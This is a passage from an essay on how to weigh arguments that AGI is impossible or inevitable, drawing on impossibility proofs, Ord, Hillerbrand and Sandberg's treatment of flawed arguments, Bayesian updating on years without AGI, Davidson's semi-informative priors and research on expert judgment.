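Squaring the circle, a problem from ancient Greek geometry, means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. A circle with a radius of 1 has an area of π, so the square needs sides of length √π. With these tools we can construct only lengths that we could calculate from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Every such number is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution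 of any such equation. It follows that √π isn't either, so the square cannot be constructed.

That rules out every construction with those tools, but not constructions that use other tools. If we roll the circle half a turn along a line, it covers a distance of exactly π, and we can then construct √π with a compass and straightedge.

| Claim | Main reason for it | What the reason covers | Outcome |
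|---|---|---|---|
| We can't learn what stars are made of | We can only look at them | Methods that do not analyse starlight | False |
| People can't build a practical flying machine | Weight grows faster than wing area | Enlargements of a single design | False |
| Atoms can't be a useful source of power | Most particles miss the nucleus | Bombardment with charged particles | False |
| Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine | Conservation of energy | Every machine | Still stands |
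| Nobody can square the circle with compass and straightedge | Lindemann's proof | Every construction with those tools | Proved |

The two claims that stood are each backed by a proof or a well-tested law that covers exactly what was claimed. The reasons given for the others rule out only some of the ways people might succeed. Newcomb wondered whether engineers would have to give up on flight as mathematicians had given up on squaring the circle, but he had no proof that covered all possible aircraft. Arguments that AGI is impossible have a similar gap. Those that use theorems by Gödel or Hirahara start from a correct proof about something other than AGI, and those about complex systems or unspoken knowledge mostly show that the known methods fall short.

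### Why collected anecdotes give no base rate

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned stories like these into a rule, now called Clarke's first law. Under this rule, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke supported it with memorable examples but didn't count how often such scientists had been right or wrong.

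To find how often impossibility claims fail, we need the total number of claims as well as the number of failures. Fifty failures would be a failure rate of 50% if scientists had made 100 such claims, but 1% if they had made 5,000. Nobody knows the total. Collections of famous failures are also biased, because people enjoy retelling a great thinker's blunder but rarely mention a physicist who correctly said that a particular perpetual motion machine wouldn't work. Hearnshaw notes, for example, that astronomers have often quoted Comte's passage to ridicule him.

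The result would also depend on what counts as a claim. A physicist who rejects a thousand perpetual motion machines might have made a thousand correct claims or only one. Even a careful count would mix claims based on proofs with claims based on hunches, so we could learn little from the average about any particular argument.

Claims that something is possible have the same problem. Newcomb thought, in the essay that dismissed aeroplanes, that physicists might one day learn to control gravity, and they still can't. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests two counts that would help, both as future work. One is how often scientific fields achieve their most ambitious central aims. The other is how many of the seemingly crazy technologies predicted between about 1850 and 1920 were eventually built.

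### What an argument is worth if it might be wrong

Without a base rate, we can still reason about the argument itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) presents a method for doing this, developed to study the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A safety report may put the risk at one in a billion, but that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the total risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

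Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to reports that call something completely impossible. For AGI, the formula is

P(impossible) = P(impossible | sound) × P(sound) + P(impossible | unsound) × P(unsound).

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. If a sound argument concludes that AGI is impossible, then AGI is impossible, so P(impossible | sound) is 1. P(impossible | unsound) is the chance that AGI is impossible for some other reason, perhaps one nobody has thought of.

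Consider a reader who has studied an impossibility argument and the objections to it, and who gives it a 10% chance of being sound. Her background doubt is 2%. Her probability that AGI is impossible should be

1 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.118, or 11.8%.

The table shows how this figure changes with her two judgements.

| Chance that the argument is sound | No background doubt | 2% background doubt | 10% background doubt |
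|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 11.8% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.2% | 91% |

If she later finds a fatal error in the argument, her doubt falls to 2% rather than zero, because refuting an argument for impossibility doesn't prove that AGI is possible. Until then, her doubt depends mostly on how likely she thinks the argument is to be sound, unless she thinks it very weak.

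A reader also has to check that the proof's conclusion is about AGI. Suppose she thinks a proof that no computer can learn to imitate people closely has a 60% chance of being correct. If it is correct, she thinks there is only a 15% chance that AGI defined by performance is also impossible. The proof then adds 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points, to her probability that such AGI is impossible.

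### Where arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues split the chance of soundness into three parts. The background theory (T) has to be good enough for the purpose, the model (M) has to describe the case in question, and the calculations (C) have to be correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

They give a historical example of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old from the rate at which it loses heat. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software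 used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Small errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, and a check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Journals retract papers only for the worst errors, so even a published argument that nobody disputes probably has at least a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw.

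In the arguments about AGI, the model is usually the weakest part. A reader might be 99% sure of the theory of computation behind a proof and 95% sure that its steps are correct, but think there is only a 10% chance that its formal task describes what an AGI has to do. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. A computer check of every step would raise the 95% to almost 100%, but the total would still be under 10%. Better evidence that the formal task matches AGI could raise the total much further.

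### Several arguments with the same premise

There are many arguments that AGI is impossible, and someone who doubts each of them might still be impressed by the number. Take five, each with a 10% chance of being sound. Adding these chances gives 50%, but the method must be wrong, because eleven such arguments would give 110%. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

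1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With a background doubt of 2%, the probability that AGI is impossible would be about 42%.

But arguments that share a premise all fail if it is false. Suppose that all five assume a machine must work the way a human mind does in order to match it, and that this assumption has a 12% chance of being true. However many arguments depend on it, the chance that at least one of them is sound can't exceed 12%. The probability that AGI is impossible is then at most

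0.12 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 14%,

a third of the figure for independent arguments.

In a good set of arguments, each still works if the others fail. Ord and colleagues found an example in a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't evaporate, it couldn't lose its electric charge either, so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. And if that was wrong too, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed stars we can still see. Someone making a strong case that AGI is impossible could look for arguments that back one another up in this way.

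### What the years without AGI show

If AGI is impossible, it will certainly not have arrived by any given date. If it is going to come, each year without it has some chance of being just part of the wait. The years without AGI are therefore evidence that it is impossible, and the formula for q, the probability that AGI is ever built, tells us how strong. For simplicity, assume that people will eventually build AGI if they can, so that 1 − q is the probability that it is impossible. Bayes' rule then gives

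P(impossible | none by t) = (1 − q) / [(1 − q) + q(1 − F(t))],

where F(t) is the probability that AGI arrives by date t, given that it arrives at all. The table starts from three different levels of doubt.

| Share of expected arrival dates that have passed, F(t) | Initial doubt 2% | Initial doubt 10% | Initial doubt 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 46% |
| 75% | 8% | 31% | 63% |
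| 90% | 17% | 53% | 81% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 98% |

Someone who gives a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and spreads the other 90% over possible arrival dates, should raise that 10% to 18% if AGI hasn't arrived once half of the spread has passed, and to 53% once nine tenths has. Each time the remaining share halves, the odds that AGI is impossible double. Someone who is quite sure of an early date should therefore quickly lose confidence that AGI is possible if that date passes, while someone whose dates stretch over several centuries should hardly change her mind in a decade.

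The formula keeps F fixed, and that can exaggerate the effect. A forecaster who has waited in vain may have been wrong about the schedule instead. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, 45% that it will come on a fast schedule and 45% that it will come on a slow one. By some later date, nine tenths of the dates on the fast schedule have passed, but only one tenth of those on the slow schedule. If AGI hasn't arrived, her probability that it is impossible should be

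0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

Had she considered only the fast schedule, it would be 53%. Most of the lost probability goes to the slow schedule.

The calculation also uses only the fact that AGI did not arrive in those years. If AI systems improved greatly in that time, that improvement usually supports the opposite conclusion.

### Davidson's estimate from past failure

Davidson used a model of this kind to ask what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

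He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2019 counts as a failed attempt, n is 64, so the chance for the following year is 1/66 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the rule also implies that the first year of AI research had a 50% chance of success, which is absurdly high. Davidson replaced this with a first-year chance of 1/X. In the version he favours, the chance after n failed years is

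1 / (X + n).

He thinks X should be somewhere between 100 and 1,000, and his central value is 300.

Davidson then tested what happens if the observer starts in 1956 with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. The second column of the table is calculated from his formula, and the others come from his report.

| First-year chance of AGI | Share of expected arrival dates passed by 2020 | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible | AGI by 2036, with no doubt in 1956 | AGI by 2036, with 20% doubt in 1956 |
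|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 18% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

For anyone who expected AGI to be difficult, 64 years of failure hardly change the probability that it is impossible. Davidson initially gives impossibility a probability of about 10%, which would rise to about 12% by 2020 with his central value of X. The probability rises a lot only for people who expected quick success. Davidson considers the increases in the bottom two rows implausibly large, so he rejects such high first-year chances. Someone who had expected AGI within twenty years of 1956 could likewise conclude that she had misjudged the difficulty.

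Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model treats every year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Research clearly doesn't work that way. A comment on the LessWrong forum version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calls the approach "useless" because AI research had no clear first trial to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson argues in his report that the model doesn't have to be literally true, as long as it spreads probability sensibly over the amount of time or effort that AGI might require. His argument works for the question of impossibility, since the formula for updating on failure needs only F(t), however we arrive at it. But it leaves open how to choose the first-year chance, and Davidson acknowledges that this choice is subjective and affects his results more than anything else.

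He also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of calendar years. Both grew much faster than the number of years, so on these measures the failure to build AGI by 2020 is slightly stronger evidence that it is impossible. Combining all the versions, he reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He did not intend this as a complete forecast, because he deliberately left out what AI systems can do.

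### Whose judgement to trust

Readers who can't assess an argument themselves may want to rely on experts. Armstrong and colleagues used research by the psychologist James Shanteau to work out how far to trust expert judgment. Experts tend to judge well when a task is repetitive, gives them feedback and can be broken into parts. They tend to judge badly when the task is unique, gives no feedback and leaves them disagreeing about what they are looking at. Almost every condition on Shanteau's list is unfavourable for predicting when AI will arrive. The one clear exception is that people expect some errors.

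Even in AI's early years, credentials were a poor guide to whose predictions would be accurate. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. Armstrong and colleagues could find nothing in Hubert Dreyfus's background to suggest that he knew much about AI. They write that the organisers' predictions should, by any reasonable measure, have been far more reliable than his, yet his turned out much better. The organisers had a record of solving hard problems with simple models, and they seem to have assumed that the same approach would work for language and abstraction. Rochester's computer had 73,728 bits of memory, so they also implicitly assumed that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

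Sarma and colleagues found that experts with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They also note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against, so we can't pick the people with the best record.

To assess an argument about whether something is possible, it helps to divide the argument into parts and ask who can judge each one. A complexity theorist can check whether a proof about learning is correct. A psychologist can better judge whether the formal task in the proof resembles human behaviour, and an engineer knows where present methods fail. But a claim that AGI is impossible covers every method that people might ever invent, and nobody is an expert on all of those. Rutherford knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone, but he still didn't know what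 neutrons would later make possible.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that people tend to trust someone's opinion on one subject because that person has succeeded in another. They suggest imagining that a prediction came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it still seems as convincing. They add that a non-expert can have a good argument, but her reputation can't make up for a weak premise. This test is fairest to arguments that set out every step, because readers can check them without trusting the author.

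### Claims that AGI is inevitable

The same tests apply to claims that AGI is certain to come. Ord and colleagues point out that their formula also lowers probabilities close to 100%, because it allows for mistakes in the argument.

Newcomb complained that hopes for the flying machine rested on general faith in progress. People reasoned that since engineers had laid telegraph cables under the oceans, they would solve flight too. They were right about flight, but the same reasoning would have implied that we would soon control gravity. Some people similarly argue that machines will overcome their remaining limits because they have overcome one supposed limit after another. That record is some evidence for AGI, but the limits overcome so far are likely to be the easier ones.

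"Inevitable" also claims more than "possible". AGI has to be possible in principle and practically feasible, someone has to be willing to pay for it, and no ban or disaster must permanently prevent it. A person who gives the first of these a 99% chance and each of the others 95%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put q at

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 85%.

She is very confident about every step and still sees a 15% chance that nobody ever builds AGI.

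People who are certain because they believe that AGI already exists can't carry this certainty over to a stricter definition than their own.

### When high confidence would be justified

A defender of an impossibility argument could object that this is too cautious, because some impossibility claims deserve almost complete confidence. No physicist gives a new perpetual motion machine a 2% chance of working just because Comte and Newcomb were wrong. Landgrebe and Smith could say that their claim also deserves such confidence, because it is about every possible model of a complex system, including those that use methods nobody has invented yet. On this view, they don't need to study each new AI system, just as a physicist doesn't need to study each new perpetual motion machine.

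The best case for high confidence is that an impossibility argument has the same standing as conservation of energy. If it did, we should accept it despite the history of mistaken experts. But physicists established that law by testing predictions that could have failed. Suppose an impossibility argument starts with a 10% chance of being sound and predicts that machines will fail at a task where, if the argument were wrong, they would have an even chance of succeeding. If they fail, the odds that the argument is sound double, from 1:9 to 2:9. After ten independent predictions of this kind, all made in advance and all correct, the odds are 1,024:9, or a probability of about 99%. One clear success by a machine at a task the argument rules out would refute it.

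No argument against AGI has a record like that. The ARC-AGI-3 games were a fairly direct test of the claim that machines can't cope with unfamiliar situations, and the leading systems mastered them within months.

AGI also differs from perpetual motion in that every human brain is a physical system with human-level intelligence, whereas nobody has ever found a natural object that creates energy. A law of nature that ruled out AGI would have to allow brains to grow but prevent anyone from building something that performs as well, and nobody has stated such a law precisely enough to test it.

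Someone who sees a 2% chance that AGI is impossible before considering an argument for that claim has to be about 90% sure the argument is sound to end up 90% sure that AGI is impossible. To reach that confidence through Landgrebe and Smith's argument, she would have to be nearly certain that Rapaport is wrong both that their survey of known kinds of model leaves room for new mathematics and that a machine can match human performance without a model of the brain.
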